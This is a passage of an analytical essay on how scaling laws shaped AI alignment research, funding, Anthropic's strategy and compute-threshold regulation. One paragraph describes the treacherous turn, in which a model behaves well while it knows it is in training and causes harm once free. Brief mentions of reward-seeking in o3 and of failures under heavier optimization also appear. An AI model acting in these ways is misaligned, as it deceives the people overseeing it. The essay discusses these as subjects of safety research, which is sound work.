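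Cotra recommended using models with far more than 1 billion parameters, but she did not count making a model larger as alignment work. She based her argument on what GPT-3 could do rather than on scaling laws, although she expected models to keep growing and thanked Kaplan for comments on a draft. She noted that existing research agendas had mostly taken shape before about 2019, at a time when researchers had no access to models that could outdo people at tasks like giving advice.

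She also considered whether impressive demonstrations would attract more investment in scaling. AI as a whole received tens of billions of dollars a year, about 100 times as much as the work she had in mind. An extra dollar for that work would therefore have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI as a whole by the same proportion as that work, which she thought unlikely.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, makes that estimate look less reliable. Nobody has measured how much of the investment that followed ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, and OpenAI might have found another way to make a usable chatbot. But a single popular product could plausibly attract a hundred times as much investment as the research behind it cost.

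### What the theorists objected to

Yudkowsky's comments on a draft were friendlier than Cotra had expected. She had written that most MIRI researchers probably considered such work very unpromising or even harmful. After he objected, she described his own position as "cautious relative optimism".

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that her approach treated the model as a black box. GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model use it. He had more hope for research that looked for the knowledge inside the network than for research that used human feedback to shape the model's behavior from outside.

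He also warned that a method that worked in sandwiching experiments might not work on much stronger systems. It might have worked only because the model could not yet understand its judges' psychology, or because the researchers had optimized it only lightly. Gao and colleagues later measured a failure caused by heavier optimization.

Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, worried that people would spend most of their time on task-specific engineering. He preferred asking researchers to make GPT-3 answer truthfully. Cotra replied that researchers would then focus on mistakes people can easily notice and neglect cases where the model knows more than its supervisors. Hubinger thought this was a good point but still feared a lot of useless product engineering.

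Another objection concerned what safety researchers call a treacherous turn, in which a capable model behaves well because it knows it is in training, then causes harm once it is free to act. Cotra admitted that her projects did not address this directly, but she expected milder forms of treachery to appear first in weaker models, where researchers could study them. Her answer depends on dangerous behaviour developing gradually, a point on which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed later that year.

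Cotra found that researchers who worked mainly with large networks liked the proposal best, and that most who did conceptual work were less enthusiastic. They may have favoured the research they were good at, or chosen their research because of their views.

### A foundation pays for it

In March 2021, Cotra stressed that her employer, Open Philanthropy, was not inviting applications for this kind of work. By the end of the year, it was inviting applications for alignment research on deep learning systems, offering up to $1 million per project over at most two years. It focused on scenarios in which developers build advanced AI out of large neural networks, and offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models.

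Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reports $16.6 million in total funding and lists 24 recipients, nearly all at universities.

| Research direction | Recipients listed |
|---|---|
| Truthful and honest AI | 8 |
| Better human feedback | 7 |
| Interpretability (how networks work inside) | 6 |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

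The call for proposals shows that the foundation was betting on large neural networks, but it doesn't cite scaling laws as the reason. Scaling laws plausibly influenced the decision, since the foundation had employed Cotra to write a forecast that depended on them. However, only two of the listed recipients fall under the research direction closest to scaling laws, measuring how risks change as systems improve.

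### Anthropic's bet

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), some of the company's founders noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter, and several worked out the scaling laws in 2019. Those results partly justified the cost of GPT-3, whose training the same team led. The founders also wanted to move the field toward systems that could read and write, because these would make it easier to experiment with human values.

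The company's early fundraising followed from this. Anthropic (2021) announced $124 million for "computationally-intensive research" on large systems and listed scaling laws among its team's earlier work. A second round, led by Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, raised $580 million. When announcing it, Anthropic cited its analysis of sudden changes in large models as evidence that researchers needed to study safety at scale.

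The 2023 document gives four direct reasons why safety research needs the most capable models:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- Researchers need to know how safety properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

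There is fairly good evidence that some safety research needs large models. RLHF made Anthropic's small models worse at many tasks and its large ones better, so a researcher with only small models could have wrongly rejected it. Højmark and colleagues' main result on reward-seeking came from o3, a system far beyond what most laboratories could build. But Anthropic's early progress in interpretability came from small language models, so the argument does not apply to all safety research.

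The argument is also weaker as a reason to found a company, since Apollo Research studied o3 by working with OpenAI, without training a comparable model. Anthropic answers that interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning require more than prompting a model, so it must develop its own. Outsiders could do much of this work if a developer gave them the model's parameters, but they would still need the developer's permission and could not decide how it trains its next model.

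In a footnote, Anthropic used compute to estimate how soon advanced AI might arrive. It guessed that the best models of 2023 used 50 times as much compute as GPT-3, and expected roughly another 1,000-fold increase over the next five years, or about fourfold a year. Many at the company thought this could produce human-level performance on most tasks. In the same document, Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 percent.

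Grok-3 was slightly ahead of this path in early 2025, but most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, or at most about six times the 2023 level. Better algorithms were deliberately left out of the footnote, and they have mattered a great deal. Anthropic bet correctly that models would rapidly become more capable, but its own models needed much less compute than expected from a simple extrapolation.

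### The race it feared

In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that research motivated by safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. It said that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, and that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research rather than releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Anthropic did not start the rush to release chatbots.

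In his notes on the document, Andy Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it did not discuss incentives. He argued that the founders, employees and investors would face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist it needed justification. He also noted that the document did not explain why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research.

*What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes another critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released models, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing that frontier. In the 2023 document, Anthropic did not promise to stay behind the frontier, so this charge depends largely on what its leaders said elsewhere. The company did write in that document that it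 planned to make public commitments not to develop models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards.

Those commitments became a central complaint in 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, accused Anthropic of weakening its safety policy that February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). On 18 November the center published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), which says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first." Anthropic went public the next day, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

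The signatories included MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and Gary Marcus, who had argued that scaling would not reach AGI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Krueger, both funded through Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different views can agree that a company's safety branding is misleading but may still disagree about what it should have done instead.

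The statement challenges one half of the bet, that a company could build frontier models and still give priority to safety. It does not dispute the other half, that some safety research needs such models. Dropping the pause commitments supports the critics, because those commitments were meant to bind the company when stopping would hurt it. It is much harder to tell how far Anthropic has sped up AI overall, since OpenAI and Google would have competed without it. But by late 2026 Anthropic was doing more than keeping up, as its Claude Fable 5.2 beat OpenAI's best model on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3.

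### Counting the operations

While some researchers used large models to study safety, others began to measure how fast the models were growing. A 2021 analysis by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, quoted by Nardo, tracked parameter counts partly because Kaplan and colleagues had shown that these mattered for performance. Chinchilla soon showed that parameter count was a flawed measure. Training compute was a better one because it also reflects the amount of data.

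In February 2022 Sevilla, Lennart Heim and four colleagues published estimates of the training compute of 123 notable systems, going back to the 1950s. They found that compute grew at different rates in different periods. The table compares these rates with the earlier estimate in OpenAI's "AI and compute".

| Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | About 20 months | 1.5-fold |
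| Deep learning, from 2010 | About 6 months | 4-fold |
| Largest models, from late 2015 | About 10 months | 2.3-fold |
| OpenAI's estimate for 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |

Estimates of how fast training compute grows depend heavily on which systems are included. Sevilla's group treated the largest models as a separate series, which started 10 to 100 times higher than the rest and grew more slowly. The rate for that series implies 12-fold growth over three years, whereas Epoch AI's later estimate for the largest runs implies 64- to 125-fold growth. A forecaster who used the slower rate in 2022 would have badly underestimated the compute used to train the largest models of 2025.

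Several members of the group founded Epoch, later Epoch AI, in 2022 to improve forecasts of transformative AI and inform strategy. This purpose explicitly linked measuring compute to planning for AI.

Heim connected the measurement of compute to policy in a series of posts in autumn 2021, arguing that compute was unusually suitable for governance. Large data centres take up space and use a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide. These facts don't depend on scaling laws, but controlling compute helps AI safety only if compute strongly affects what AI systems can do, and the scaling laws were among the best evidence that it did.

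Not every restriction on chips can be attributed to this argument. In October 2022 the United States limited exports of advanced chips to China, citing military uses and human rights abuses. Officials may have known about scaling laws, but that does not establish that they influenced the decision.

### Thresholds in law

The clearest policy use of training compute came a year later, when governments began using it to decide which models needed special attention.

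| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government on training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Model testing, risk reduction and reports of serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, with enforcement powers due a year later |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Published safety information and reports of critical incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |

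Training GPT-4 took about twice the compute of the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. The American executive order therefore mainly targeted models that did not yet exist, while the European law covered the leading models of the day. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a small specialized model could be dangerous.

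The European law describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". This wording reflects the general assumption that more compute makes models more capable, but it doesn't show that any particular scaling law influenced the legislation. A scaling law could not have supplied the compute thresholds, because nobody knew at what loss a model would become dangerous, so lawmakers had to choose round numbers near or above the compute used in the largest existing training runs.

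A compute threshold is practical because a developer can calculate the compute before training starts, whereas it can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. The threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford runs of that size.

### What a threshold misses

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for fixed thresholds to work well. For example, if better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would need only about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European threshold. At the slower rate that Patel and Han measured in small models, it would need about 1.5 × 10²⁵, still far below the American threshold.

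As training budgets grow, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, about two years after GPT-4 became the first. A threshold can therefore cover many models that are no longer remarkable and miss a remarkable newer one that was trained more efficiently.

If most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, a threshold intended for models well beyond GPT-4 may not cover many of the strongest models available. Their legal position depends partly on whether that figure includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which California also counts. A developer with even one model above the threshold still has some duties under the law.

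Neither law counts the compute a model uses when it answers users, though this kind of compute made a large difference for both Jones's Hex agents and o3. A model below the threshold could therefore become much more capable when someone pays for more computation per answer. Pachocki's proposed limit on loss would account for better pretraining algorithms, but it would also leave out the compute used to answer users.

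Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to such criticism in 2024 by recommending compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination. Tests of what those models can do would then determine the precautions. The European law partly works this way. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below it. The filter can still fail if regulators never examine an efficient model because it used too little compute.
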